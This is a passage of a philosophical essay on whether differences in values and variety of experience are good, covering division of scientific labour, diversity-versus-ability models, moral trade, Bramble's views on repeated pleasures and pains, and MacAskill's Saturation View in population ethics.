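Suppose there are 20 chemists, k is 0.1, and p is 0.5 for X-rays and 0.3 for models. The best division is 13 people on X-rays and 7 on models, which gives the group a 51% chance of success. If everyone uses X-rays, the chance is 43%. If there are just five chemists, however, they should all use X-rays.

Chemists who care only about winning a prize may divide themselves between methods better than chemists who each choose the most promising one. Suppose everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of the prize. When all 20 chemists use X-rays, each has a 2.2% chance, and the first to switch to building models would have 2.9%. Others would follow until 16 used X-rays and 4 built models, which would give the group a 50% chance of success. But if a method needs several workers before it makes much progress, nobody gains by switching alone, and the group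 can get stuck on one method. Kitcher suggests that laboratory heads can solve this problem by moving their whole staff at once.

The prize-seekers compete, but they all want the same kind of thing. Differences in final goals could also help. Kitcher mentions national loyalty and devotion to political causes as motives that might keep people working on unpopular ideas. In his argument, these motives matter only for their effect on the search.

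The history of stomach ulcers shows what can happen when a search narrows too early. Researchers once took seriously both the theory that acid causes ulcers and the theory that bacteria do. In 1954, the gastroenterologist Palmer reported that he had examined tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach. Most researchers then abandoned the bacterial theory. But Palmer had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant bacterium well. Robin Warren saw it in 1979, and in 2005 he and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize for discovering that it is the main cause of ulcers.

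A group can make this kind of mistake even if nobody is careless. In one model of a scientific community, researchers repeatedly choose between two methods without knowing how often each succeeds. Each researcher uses whichever method currently looks better, shares her results with colleagues in her network, and updates her beliefs on the results she sees. Suppose the old method works 50% of the time and the new one 51%. The new method will succeed fewer than 500 times in about a quarter of batches of 1,000 trials. If everyone sees a batch like that early on, they may all drop the new method, and nobody will collect the evidence that would correct them.

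The group is less likely to make this mistake if its members see only some of one another's results, or if they start with opinions too extreme for one bad batch of results to change. If both are true, though, they may never agree, and some will keep using the worse method. In this model, differences help most when they last long enough for a proper test and then disappear. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that this holds for group problem solving in general, while *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) warns that what keeps scientists diverse can also delay agreement on a successful theory.

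If different ways of life are experiments in this sense, the reason for having them is temporary, because continued disagreement would be a waste once people had found the best way to live. Mill's point about boots would still apply, because people's feet will differ however much they learn.

### Whether diversity beats ability

Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, make a bolder claim. In their model, every possible solution to a problem has a value, and one solution is the best. A problem solver is a procedure that starts from any solution and moves to one at least as good, or stays where it is. As *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* explains, solvers in a group take turns. When one gets stuck, another tries to improve on its solution, and the group stops when nobody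 can. Hong and Page's theorem makes these assumptions:

- Every solver fails to reach the best solution from at least one starting point.
- At every solution except the best, at least one solver can find an improvement.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.
- Using the same solver twice in a row achieves no more than using it once.

Suppose we draw N solvers at random from a pool with unlimited copies of each. According to the theorem, with probability one, there are numbers N and N₁ for which a random group of N₁ solvers does better than the best N₁ of the N.

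The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), shows that the theorem needs a further assumption, that no two solutions have the same value, and argues that it is then trivial. She imagines a pool of six solvers, one for each face of a die. If we throw the die 50 times and take a copy of the matching solver each time, the group will almost certainly include all six, who together always find the best solution. If we throw it 10,000 times and take the 50 best solvers, we will almost certainly get 50 copies of the same one, which achieve no more than a single copy and so sometimes get stuck. The random group wins because it contains all six solvers, including the best one. An employer choosing among real applicants can't hire 50 copies of one person, so she can't use the theorem to decide whom to hire.

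Hong and Page also ran a simulation with much smaller groups. In it, 2,000 points are arranged in a circle, each with a value, and each solver has a list of three different numbers from 1 to 20. A solver with the list 12, 4, 13 checks the point 12 ahead, then 4, then 13, and moves whenever it finds a higher value. There are 6,840 such solvers, and ten chosen at random did better together than the ten best individual solvers.

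Thompson reproduced this result but doubts that diversity explains it. Hong and Page measured diversity by counting how often two solvers had different numbers in the same position. When Thompson chose groups with the highest possible diversity on this measure, they did worse than the median random group. This is good evidence that the measure doesn't capture what makes random groups successful, but weaker evidence against diversity itself, because the random group she describes already scored 131 out of a possible 135, compared with 120 for the ten best solvers.

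The result also depends on the problem. In later simulations, groups of the best performers did better than diverse groups when nearby solutions had similar values, though diverse groups could regain the advantage if solvers had a larger pool of methods. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated Hong and Page's models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that the models provide no reliable evidence of when it does.

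Even a sound version of the theorem would concern differences in methods, not values. The University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* explains that diversity here means differences in how people represent problems and try to solve them. The solvers all agree on which solutions are better, so each can build on the others' work. If Ruth and Nora take turns revising the plan for a park, but Ruth prefers a bandstand and Nora a running track, each will keep undoing the other's change and they will never settle on a plan.

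### Trading with people who want different things

The benefit of differing values is clearer when people can trade. Suppose Ruth and Nora each have 6 apples and 6 pears. Nora gets 3 units of utility from an apple and 1 from a pear, while Ruth gets 1 from an apple and 3 from a pear. Each starts with 24 units. If they swap all of Nora's pears for all of Ruth's apples, each has 36. If Ruth had Nora's tastes, no swap could benefit both, because whatever one gained the other would lose. Each judges the swap by her own utility function, so the example doesn't require comparing utility between people.

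Different values are one of several sources of gains from trade. People with identical values can also gain if they own different things or specialise in making different things. Suppose Nora has 12 apples and Ruth has 12 pears, and each woman's utility is her number of apples multiplied by her number of pears. Trading six apples for six pears raises each woman's utility from 0 to 36.

Whether a society gains from differing values also depends on what those values are about. If Ruth wants to buy the only cello for sale, she is better off if her neighbours prefer running, because they won't compete with her for it. But if she wants nobody to go hungry, she has reason to hope that everyone shares her goal, since they would then be her allies.

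The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Moral Trade*, extends the idea of trade to moral disagreements. Both people in a moral trade feel that the world is better or that they have met their moral obligations more fully, whereas in an ordinary trade they feel that they themselves are better off. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Moral trade* gives the example of Greg, who cares strongly about Paul becoming a vegetarian, and Paul, who cares strongly about Greg giving to anti-poverty charities. Each also thinks his own change would be an improvement but hasn't made it. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat if Greg gives 1% of his income to anti-poverty charities. Suppose each values the other's change at 5 and his own, after including the burden on himself, at −1. Each then values the agreement at 4.

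They can make this bargain only if they trust each other. Paul has to believe that Greg will pay, and that Greg wouldn't have given the money anyway. Moral trade gives people who disagree a good reason to cooperate. But although Paul and Greg's disagreement makes the trade possible, it doesn't follow that they are better off for disagreeing. If Paul cared as much about animals as Greg does, he would have given up meat without asking for anything in return.

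### Keeping several values alive

Someone who is unsure which moral view is right has a different reason to want other people's views to survive. Suppose a society gives one view a 60% chance of being right and another a 40% chance, and living by the wrong view achieves nothing of value. If everyone adopts the likelier view and never reconsiders, the society can expect to achieve 60% of the possible value.

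The society could instead maintain both views for the first tenth of its history, achieving half of the possible value during that time, and then settle on whichever looks better. If by then it has a 90% chance of choosing correctly, it can expect 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 86% of the possible value. If it still has only a 60% chance, it can expect 59%, slightly less than the 60% it could expect by choosing immediately. Diversity helps here only if people learn more about which view is better before they choose.

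A society could in principle learn this way without differences in values, if everyone were equally unsure and gave both views a fair hearing. In practice, the people who hold a view are usually the ones who work out the best arguments for it. The Quakers who condemned slavery in the eighteenth century were a small minority, and a society where everyone had come to share the majority's values would have had no such critics. But this argument supports preserving only values that have some chance of being right, and it assumes that there is something to be right about, such as a moral truth or what people would accept after long reflection. Like the argument from scientific research, it would stop applying once people had found the answer.

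### Costs of disagreement in a group

A group that has to act together can lose a lot when its members have different final goals. Suppose a village of 100 people can afford a concert hall or a swimming pool but not both, and 60 want the hall while 40 want the pool. Either choice will disappoint at least 40 people. If all 100 wanted the hall, building it would disappoint nobody. The problem would be much smaller if the villagers were choosing books, because each could buy their own.

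Karen Jehn, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale looked for such costs in a 1999 study of 92 work groups, measuring three kinds of diversity separately. Neale and a co-author later described the study in Scientific American.

| Kind of diversity | How they measured it | What went with more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | Education and role in the firm | More conflict about the task, and better performance |
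| Social | Sex and age | Higher morale |
| Value | Perceived differences in goals and values | More personal conflict, and less satisfaction, commitment and wish to stay |

This fits the distinction between methods and goals. People who know different things argue about how to do the job, and they do it better as a result. Stanford Graduate School of Business (1999) calls differences in goals and values potentially the most damaging kind. It explains that once a team has accepted a common goal, problems are easier to deal with because its members know they share the same intentions. Jehn and her colleagues also found that the benefit of informational diversity depended partly on how much the members' values differed.

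The result for values calls for caution, partly because it depends on what group members perceived, and people who already dislike each other may assume that their values differ. The harm was also to morale, and unhappy teams can still do good work. Finally, the teams in Stanford's account worked for a relocation company. Two movers who disagree about whether speed or care matters more will probably quarrel, but they can carry a sofa together even if one cares most about religion and the other about football. So the study is better evidence about disagreement over a shared task than about differences in what people want from life.

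*What Differences Make a Difference?*, a 2005 review of research on diversity in teams, concludes that most of the evidence supports the pessimistic view that diversity creates social divisions that harm performance. The review covers diversity in general, so it provides less evidence about differences in values.

### Whether differences in values are good in themselves

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin (1969) argues that when people agree about ends, only questions about means remain, and these are not political. He doubts that people could ever agree so fully. In a passage quoted in Persuasion, he says that experience gives us no reason to think all good things are compatible, and that people have to choose between "ends equally ultimate". If liberty and equality are both ultimate ends, for example, a society may have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

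Berlin's view explains why thoughtful people may keep disagreeing, and it is a good reason not to force them all to live by one ranking of values, but it doesn't show that their disagreement is good. The conflict he describes is between the values themselves, so one person who recognised all of them would still face it. Two people could also agree that solitude and family life are equally valuable, and one could still become a hermit and the other a father. Berlin associates the conflict with tragedy, which suggests that he sees it as a loss. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his account of value pluralism contains many ambiguities.

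The legal philosopher Joseph Raz connects diversity more closely to a good life. He argues that people can be autonomous, meaning they shape their own lives, only if they have an adequate range of worthwhile options. He imagines a man trapped in a pit with enough food to survive. The man can decide when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his left ear, but nothing important.

Other people's values help provide such options. Ruth couldn't play in a string quartet if nobody else loved music, and she would find it hard to be a historian where nobody cared about the past. If having a range of options is part of autonomy itself, this diversity may be more than an external means to it. But people with the same final goal can provide many options too, since a society of hedonists would still want surgeons, cooks and musicians. Raz also thinks that autonomy is valuable only when people use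 it to pursue good things, so a neighbour who loves cruelty adds nothing worthwhile to Ruth's choices. And he requires only an adequate range of options, so people who already have one could lose a way of life that none of them would ever have chosen and be no less autonomous.

Mill comes closest to valuing differences for their own sake. He writes near the end of his chapter that it is good for people to differ "even though not for the better". But earlier in the chapter he explains that meeting someone unlike ourselves helps by drawing our attention to our own faults, the other person's strengths, and the chance of combining the best of both. That reason would no longer apply if two people had already learned everything they could from each other.

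## Whether variety is good in itself within a life

Mill wrote about differences between people, but several philosophers have made a similar claim about the experiences and achievements within one life. Ruth's life contains music, parenthood and scholarship, while Nora's contains little except running. On this view, Ruth's life could be better because it is more varied, even if the good things in each life added up to the same amount.

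### What the claim says

The claim is that if the parts of two lives are equally good in total, the more varied life is better. A part's goodness here means how good it would be on its own. Suppose Ruth has two free evenings. She can hear the same string quartet on both, or hear it on one and swim in the sea on the other. Each evening would be worth 10 on its own, so the parts add up to 20 either way. If variety is good in itself, the quartet and the swim are better for her than two quartets.

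The claim that variety is good in itself differs from the familiar point that variety prevents boredom. If Ruth enjoyed the second quartet less than the first, it might be worth only 7, and the comparison would be 17 against 20. Variety would then be a means to enjoyment, and a pill that kept her from tiring of the music would work just as well.

Nor is it the claim that each kind of good has diminishing value. Suppose x hours of music are worth √x, and so are x hours of swimming. Sixteen hours of music are worth 4, and four hours of each are also worth 4, since 2 + 2 = 4. Someone who believes only in diminishing value should be indifferent between these, while someone who thinks variety is good in itself should prefer the mixture. (If an hour of music loses value merely because it resembles earlier hours, the two claims are hard to tell apart.)

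The claim doesn't follow from pluralism either. A pluralist could accept friendship and knowledge as two basic values and add up the amounts, so that it made no difference how a life was divided between them. A hedonist, on the other hand, could value variety among pleasures.

The claim that variety is good in itself holds only for variety among good things. A torturer does not benefit his victim by using a different method every day.

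### Brentano and Moore on wholes and parts

The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano thought it better to combine two unlike goods than two similar ones, a principle now known as the good of variation. For example, seeing a beautiful painting and then hearing a beautiful piece of music would be better than seeing the painting twice, even if each experience were equally good on its own. Chisholm (1986) developed several of Brentano's suggestions about intrinsic value.

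Brentano held that a thing is good if it is correct to love it, according to PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. On that account, the painting and the music are better together if it is correct to prefer the combination. But a hedonist who doesn't feel that preference, or who attributes it to habit, can deny that the preference is correct. Brentano's principle may describe what many people prefer without giving her a reason to agree.

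She might also object that equally good parts must make equally good wholes. Moore's principle of organic unities, mentioned earlier, answers this objection. Moore thought that awareness by itself has little value, and so does a beautiful object that nobody sees, but that awareness of a beautiful object is very good. He distinguished the value something has "as a whole" from its value "on the whole":

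value on the whole = sum of the values of the parts + value as a whole.

Two quartets might then be worth 20 + 0, and a quartet and a swim 20 + 2.

However, Moore's principle permits the extra 2 but gives no reason to believe in it. A monk who has said the same prayers every morning for fifty years might think that the repetition makes them worth more, and Moore's equation can represent his view just as well. Defenders of variety still need to show that the extra value exists and is positive.

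### Balance or a single excellence

Hurka applies a similar idea to achievement. On his ideal of the well-rounded life, it is better to develop several human capacities than to develop one and neglect the rest, and the more lopsided a life is, the more the neglected capacities matter. Suppose someone achieves x in mathematics and y in music, and the value of her life is

x + y + √(xy).

The last term is the value of balance. A life with 10 units of achievement in mathematics and none in music is worth 10, while a life with 5 in each is worth 15. Someone who pursued only mathematics would need 15 units of achievement in it to match the balanced life.

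A person who concentrates on one subject for years often achieves more than she would by dividing those years between two. If she reaches 20 in mathematics, her life is better than the balanced one even by this formula. The ideal therefore doesn't imply that people with a great talent should spread their efforts, only that they lose something by specializing, which their achievements may outweigh.

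A life devoted to one excellence is a harder problem for the value of variety when its total achievement equals that of a varied life. A mathematician whose work builds on itself for forty years might achieve as much in total as someone who does respectable work in mathematics, sculpture and politics. Many people would think the mathematician's life at least as good. In her later proofs she answers questions that arose from her earlier ones, and this depth seems to be another case of a whole that is worth more than the sum of its parts. If so, variety is at most one of several ways for the parts of a life to fit together well, and it may compete with depth. Hurka could accept this, but his ideal would then give no general reason to prefer Ruth's life to one of equal achievement in a single field.

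### Pleasures that only repeat

Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, argues that "purely repeated" pleasures add nothing in themselves to how well a person's life goes as a whole. He calls a pleasure purely repeated if it introduces nothing qualitatively new in terms of pleasurableness into the person's life.

Bramble uses this thesis to defend hedonism against the objection that it ranks a pig's life too highly. In an example by the philosopher Fred Feldman, a man called Porky spends all his time in a pigsty, where he gets great pleasure from sex with the pigs and is never bored or lonely. His life seems worse than a normal human life, however long Porky lives. Part of Bramble's explanation is that the pleasures of love, learning and art may be greater than bodily pleasures, though harder to notice. They build up slowly, have no particular location in the body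 and arise only when a person is attending to something else.

The other part is that Porky's pleasures soon become more of the same. By contrast, getting to know one friend feels different from getting to know another, and learning algebra feels different from learning to ride a bicycle. Heathwood suggested that Porky could keep moving to new farms and animals. Bramble replies that these would mostly just be new ways of getting the same pleasure.

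Bramble, in *The Role of Pleasure in Well-Being*, also discusses Roger Crisp's example of an oyster whose only experience is mild pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath. Suppose a good human life contains 8,000 units of pleasure and the oyster gets 1 unit a year. If we add up pleasure, the oyster's life is better once it has lasted more than 8,000 years. If repeated pleasures add nothing, the extra years don't make the oyster's life any better.

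This answer remains hedonist in Bramble's sense, because two people with the same pleasures and pains would still be equally well off. But it is hard to believe about everyday pleasures. Bramble imagines Mary, who enjoys her coffee in just the same way every morning. He says that many apparent repetitions contain something new, such as a different café or conversation, and that the others can still relax her, clear her head and keep her going until something new comes along.

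These replies explain much of the value of coffee, but perhaps not all of it. Suppose Mary drinks one more identical cup and dies unexpectedly in her sleep an hour later. The coffee has almost no time to lead to anything else. On Bramble's view, a tasteless cup would have been almost as good for her, yet her enjoyment seems to have been worth something.

### Repeated pains

Pain causes more trouble for the thesis. Timmerman and Pereira (2019), in *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False*, present Bramble with a dilemma. If repeated pains are still bad but repeated pleasures are worthless, pleasure and pain affect well-being in implausibly different ways. Someone who had already felt every pleasure she could, and had a slight headache once a week, could only lose by living longer, however much she enjoyed her days. But if repeated pains don't matter either, an eternity of pleasure would be no better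 than an eternity of suffering for someone who had already felt every kind of pleasure and pain, because neither would change her well-being over her whole life.

Bramble, in *Passé Pains*, applies his thesis to pains as well. He notes that adults often stop minding injections, and that he no longer minds turbulence on a flight, though he still finds it uncomfortable. He thinks people stop minding such pains because they implicitly recognise them as more of the same. On his view, what is strictly bad for a person is that her life contained some pain of a given kind, so each occurrence need not be counted as bad separately. Repeated pains can still do harm by interfering with pleasures or by leading to new pains, such as despair.

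These examples have another explanation. The philosopher Gwen Bradford, whose view Bramble criticises, argues that a pain is bad because of how it feels, but that not minding it can cancel the badness. Her view and Bramble's both imply that turbulence does the seasoned traveller no harm in itself. But only Bradford's implies that a hundredth migraine is bad in itself for a woman who minds it as much as her first, and here her view is much more plausible.

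Bramble could say that we are thinking of the migraine's effects. We can remove those by imagining a patient who has the same painful procedure every day, is given a drug that erases her memory of it each time, and would otherwise be asleep. The pain can't make her despair about earlier days, and it doesn't keep her from any pleasure. An anaesthetic still seems to benefit her as much on the hundredth day as on the first. This is strong evidence that repetition alone doesn't make a pain harmless, and it makes the matching claim about pleasure harder to accept.

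A milder thesis is that repetition reduces the value of a pleasure without removing it, and in his chapter on pleasure Bramble says only that repeated pleasures contribute "little or no" value. The consequences depend on how quickly the value falls. If each occurrence counts for half as much as the one before, the total never reaches twice the value of the first. The oyster's life then never becomes as good as a human life, however long it lasts, but by the same rule a million hours of identical agony are less than twice as bad as a single hour.

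If the nth occurrence counts for 1/n as much as the first, the total has no upper limit. A million hours of agony are then about 14 times as bad as one hour, which still seems far too low. The oyster's total also eventually exceeds the human's. Timmerman and Pereira similarly argue that Bramble can escape their dilemma only by giving up the claim that repetition adds nothing, and that doing so weakens his answer to the objection about lower pleasures.

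### The same hour for ever

These views differ in an extreme case. Suppose hearing the string quartet is the best hour Ruth could ever have. In one future she hears it over and over, with the same delight every time, because a change to her brain has made boredom impossible. In the other, every hour is different but exactly as good as the quartet.

We can avoid comparing infinite totals by comparing only the first million hours of each future. If only the sum of pleasure matters, the two are equally good. The varied future is better under Brentano's principle and under Bramble's thesis, which implies that the repeated future adds nothing to Ruth's life after the first hour. By Hurka's ideal, the varied future is better only if its hours develop different capacities, and listening to a million different quartets might not develop different capacities.

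Most people would probably choose the varied future, but perhaps for reasons unrelated to variety. As with the experience machine, they may not accept the stipulations and may imagine being bored anyway. Also, if Ruth remembered hearing the quartet 999 times, the next performance wouldn't be the same experience as the first. Exact repetition would require her to forget, but then she couldn't learn anything or get to know anyone, and she would lose sight of her child.

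A fair test must therefore remove her memory in the varied future too. Each hour would be wonderful and unlike the others, but she would never know that they differed, and nothing she did in one hour could affect the next. The varied future may still be better, but that now seems much less clear. This suggests that people value new experiences largely for what they can build from them, such as knowledge, skill and friendship. If so, much of the value of variety within a life is instrumental.

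A smaller case gives a similar result. Suppose Ruth will have two dreams tonight and forget each as soon as it ends. She can have the same marvellous dream twice or two different, equally marvellous dreams. It is hard to see why she should prefer either option. Someone who thinks variety is good in itself could answer that one different dream adds only a little variety, and that small differences add up over a million hours. That is possible, but the case for variety then depends mostly on the judgement about the million hours, which is harder to make reliably than the judgement about two dreams.

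### Boredom as a value and boredom as a bias

Yudkowsky counts the capacity for boredom among the values whose loss could ruin the future. *Rationality Reading Group*, a set of LessWrong notes on his essays, summarises his argument that we should not expect an arbitrary AI that maximises expected utility to develop human boredom. Such an AI might find the best hour and repeat it for ever, producing a future that looks dull.

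The repeated future would not seem dull to the people living in it, since they couldn't be bored. We find it dull, but a critic can say that we are just feeling ordinary boredom on their behalf. Boredom is useful to an animal because it makes the animal stop doing something that no longer benefits it. In the repeated future, every hour benefits people as much as the last, so boredom would serve no purpose. If our intuition comes from boredom, then, it is no evidence that this future is bad.

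If Ruth cares about novelty for its own sake, she has reason to refuse a pill that would make her content with repetition, just as she refused the cello pill. But only people who already value novelty in this way have that reason, and the critic doubts that Ruth does. She may want novelty only because she has always needed it to avoid being bored.

Yudkowsky doesn't assume every such reaction is worth keeping. Stories in which nothing goes wrong are painful to read, and he asks whether a life of endless success would be painful in the same way. If so, he wonders whether people should rewire their brains to remove the revulsion. Wei Dai had similar doubts about his own dislike of a future without boredom.

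Others think boredom can be a response to something real. In *The (un)desirability of immortality*, Pereira and Timmerman discuss philosophers who follow Bernard Williams in doubting that living forever would be good for us. Williams thought an endless life would become unbearably tedious for someone with a fixed character. He also thought people may not be bored because they aren't noticing or reflecting enough, so curing Ruth's boredom might only hide the problem from her. Bramble speculates that people lose interest in things partly because they implicitly realise how few new pleasures those things can still give them.

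Boredom and a lack of new pleasures go together less closely than we would expect if boredom detected that lack. A small child can ask for the same story every night and love it each time, while an adult can be bored within minutes by a lecture on a subject new to him. These cases fit better with the view that boredom depends on whether paying attention seems worthwhile, which novelty often affects but doesn't settle. Boredom is therefore weak evidence that repetition is bad in itself. Boredom's usefulness to animals doesn't show that novelty is worthless in itself, since people can come to love for its own sake something they first needed for another reason.

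### Measuring variety

To say that one life is more varied than another, we need a measure of variety. Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, propose one that they introduce with the example of Noah choosing species for the ark. The diversity of a set is the sum of the values of all the attributes that at least one member has:

D(S) = sum of the weights of the attributes found in S.

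An attribute counts once, however many members share it.

Suppose Ruth can hear a string quartet, hear a jazz band or swim in the sea. Both concerts share the attribute of music, which has a weight of 4. The quartet also has intricate form (2), and the jazz has improvisation (2). The swim has bodily effort (3) and contact with nature (3).

| Experiences | Weights | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Quartet | 4 + 2 | 6 |
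| Jazz | 4 + 2 | 6 |
| Swim | 3 + 3 | 6 |
| The same quartet three times | 4 + 2 | 6 |
| Quartet and jazz | 4 + 2 + 2 | 8 |
| Quartet and swim | 4 + 2 + 3 + 3 | 12 |
| Quartet, jazz and swim | 4 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 | 14 |

Each experience scores 6 on its own. After the quartet, the swim still adds 6, but the jazz adds only 2 because Ruth has already had music. Hearing the same quartet again adds nothing.

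The result depends on which attributes count and how much. If "took place on a Tuesday" had a positive weight, hearing the quartet on a new day of the week could make Ruth's life more varied. Heathwood and Bramble's disagreement about Porky is partly about weights, since Bramble in effect gives almost no weight to a new farm. The formula makes such disagreements clear but can't settle them, because the weights depend on a view about which differences matter.

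Diversity also isn't the same as goodness. A single dull concert can have the attribute of being music just as fully as a hundred superb ones. The claim that variety is good in itself is therefore better expressed as

value of a life = G + βD,

where G is the total good in its parts, D is the diversity of the good things in it, and β says how much diversity matters. If variety is only a means to enjoyment or knowledge, β is zero and its benefits are already included in G.

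An agent could adopt this whole formula, or D alone, as its only final goal. Like the beetle collector, it would fill its life with different things while wanting just one thing for its own sake. So even if variety is good in itself, it doesn't follow that anyone should have many final goals.

An agent that cared only about D would also live very differently from Ruth. It would give up the cello, or time with a child, once more of it added no new attributes. Ruth keeps practising because she loves the cello, and she would go on even if every remaining concert were like one she had already given.

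## Whether variety is good in itself across a population

Even if variety adds nothing to Ruth's own life, it might still matter whether other people's lives differ from hers. Theories in population axiology, the part of ethics that ranks outcomes in which different people or different numbers of people exist, usually give no weight to such differences. The simplest of them, the total view, ranks outcomes by their total well-being, so a happy life counts for just as much if it is one of a billion copies as if it were unique.

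### Two worlds

In *The Saturation View*, an April 2026 Forethought draft based on work with Christian Tarsney, the philosopher William MacAskill compares two worlds with the same vast number of people. In Variety, everyone has a very good life, hardly any two people are much alike, and the best lives are only modestly better than the worst. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety, with the same character and life history. MacAskill thinks Variety is better.

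Most theories of population ethics imply the opposite, because Homogeneity has more well-being in total, has more on average and is more equal. Two principles are enough to reach that result:

- **Pareto:** If two worlds contain the same people, and the first is better for at least one of them and worse for none, the first world is better.
- **Anonymity:** If two worlds contain the same number of people at each level of well-being, they are equally good.

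The table applies them to a world of three people.

| World | Lives | Well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | A painter, an explorer and a cellist | 8, 9, 10 |
| Variety* | The same painter, explorer and cellist | 10, 10, 10 |
| Homogeneity | Three identical cellists | 10, 10, 10 |

Variety* is better than Variety by Pareto, because the painter and the explorer gain and the cellist loses nothing. Variety* and Homogeneity are equally good by Anonymity. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety, and the same argument works for any number of people.

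Anyone who prefers Variety has to give up at least one of the principles. Anonymity is the obvious one to give up, because the painter and the explorer disappear at the second step, and a theory based only on levels of well-being can't count that as a loss. But valuing variety can also conflict with Pareto. Suppose the painter and the explorer could turn themselves into copies of the cellist and would be better off for it. Pareto implies that this would improve the world, and someone who values variety enough will disagree.

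The problem gets worse when resources are limited. If computer programs can be conscious, a future civilisation might have to choose between varied people and perfect copies, which no past society has had to do. It could search for the kind of mind that produces the most well-being from a given amount of energy, then copy it exactly. Suppose the best design yields 10 units of well-being per unit of energy and the next best yields 9.9. With 1,000 units of energy, copies of the best design yield 10,000, and an even split between the two yields 9,950. On the total view, using any energy on a second kind of mind makes the outcome worse unless that kind does exactly as well as the first. MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem.

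A reader of MacAskill's replies to comments on *The Saturation View* pointed out that friendship with a copy of oneself might be worth less than friendship with someone different. If so, the most efficient thing to copy could be a whole community. The reader did not find it obvious that endless copies of an improved Earth would be worse than a more varied universe.

### Copied colonies

Livermore had already tested such a case in *Valuing Diversity* (2024). A society sends ships full of frozen embryos to other stars, where robots raise the first generation and each ship becomes a permanent colony of about a million people. Under the Identical Plan, the society splits one set of a million embryos into many sets of twins, so every colony starts with the same people. Under the Unique Plan, each colony starts with different people, which is harder, so there are fewer colonies.

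Livermore removes the practical reasons for preferring the Unique Plan. He stipulates that the Identical Plan produces enough extra colonies to outweigh any insurance that different populations might provide against unforeseen dangers. He also stipulates that the colonists don't feel their projects are worth less if others are pursuing the same ones elsewhere. The Identical Plan therefore leads to more total well-being. Livermore thinks the greater variety of people's experiences is still a reason to favour the Unique Plan.

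He calls this position heteric welfarism, from the Greek for "different". On this view, other things being equal, a world is better if the experiences in it are more diverse. Diversity is one consideration alongside the amount of well-being and how fairly it is distributed, so a large enough gain in well-being could still justify the Identical Plan. Only experience counts, so two uninhabited planets, one beautiful and one hideous, are equally good, and the extinction of a species matters for diversity only if its members experienced the world in their own way.

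The colonies are a cleaner test than Homogeneity because each contains a million different people. Nobody lives in a dull society, so it is harder to confuse the absence of variety with a boring life. The preference for variety also seems weaker here. Some of the distaste for Homogeneity may come from imagining meeting only copies of oneself.

Livermore suggests measuring diversity by distance. We start with one experience or life, repeatedly add the one most like any already included, and sum the distances between them at each step. Suppose two species of ant are 1 unit apart in how they experience the world, and each is 10 units from a monkey. The two ants score 1, an ant and a monkey score 10, and all three score 11. An exact copy is at distance 0 and adds nothing.

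The score depends on whether we compare experiences or whole lives. Suppose Abe, Betty and Caleb each have three experiences, all equally good.

| World | Abe | Betty | Caleb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Y | X, Z, Z |
| Right | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z |

Both worlds contain three of each experience, so they are equally diverse if we compare experiences. If we compare lives, Left is more diverse, although Betty and Caleb have less varied lives there. So making lives differ more from each other can make some of them less varied.

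Livermore prefers to compare lives, because it is hard to say where one experience ends and another begins. But this gives extra weight to unusual people. If there is only enough medicine for a small group with a rare culture or for the same number of people from a large, uniform group, valuing diversity favours saving the small group. Livermore allows that equal respect might override diversity here. MacAskill leans towards comparing experiences, largely to avoid helping people with unusual lives at the expense of ordinary people who are worse off.

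### Reasons to value variety

MacAskill considers two ways to explain the preference for Variety without supposing that variety is good in itself. Variety is useful for exploration and learning, and people may be mistaking that usefulness for intrinsic value. Or they may be hedging, since a future with many kinds of life is more likely to contain some of the right kind. He accepts that both considerations matter, but Homogeneity still seems worse to him after he allows for them. A critic could say that he hasn't fully allowed for them, so his case depends largely on the four arguments he gives in Forethought's draft.

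MacAskill asks us to imagine a wonderful moment, such as falling in love or a flash of creative insight, far better than anything people have experienced so far. This moment never happens, because a slightly better one would take the same resources to produce, and the world consists of near-endless repetitions of the better one. He feels this as a tremendous loss. The story encourages that feeling because it describes the missing moment and not the one that replaces it. But a more modest version is persuasive. If a moment has already occurred a trillion times, replacing one more repetition with something new and almost as good seems to improve the world.

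His second argument is that if variety is good within a life, it may also be good across lives. Most people are reluctant to repeat the best experience endlessly, which suggests to him that variety is good within a life. Some philosophers have proposed judging a world by imagining that you will live every life in it, and in Homogeneity you would live the same life over and over. But the preference for variety within a life seemed much less clear once we removed memory, and someone living all these lives in turn would not remember the earlier ones.

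MacAskill also points out that many things seem to have special value the first time they exist. Michelangelo's *David* was worth more than any replica, and the first journey to the South Pole was a greater achievement than the thousandth. Perhaps the same is true of experiences. But replicas and later journeys are usually easier, because people can copy the statue or follow the route. If a sculptor who had never heard of the *David* carved an identical statue, his achievement would seem just as great as Michelangelo's. This suggests that we value the difficulty and originality of the work rather than its being first.

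The last argument is that valuing variety helps solve several problems in population axiology. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's summary of *The Saturation View* objected that this is a reason to adopt MacAskill's particular theory, not a separate reason to think variety is valuable.

Some readers prefer Homogeneity. Another commenter on the summary said that people who reject it count variety twice, because they imagine that a uniform world would be tedious when its well-being score already includes any tedium. MacAskill replies that his view probably won't persuade people who don't share the starting intuition, but asks them to reconsider repetition within a life and the problems with the total view. The charge of double counting is plausible for Homogeneity itself, but less plausible for the trillionth repetition, where nobody in either outcome is bored and the alternative still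 seems better to many people.

### How the Saturation View works

On the Saturation View, an extra experience adds less value when the world already contains many like it. Every possible type of experience (or life) has a place on a map, with similar types close together. Well-being is not part of the type, so two cello concerts can be of the same type even if one player enjoys hers more.

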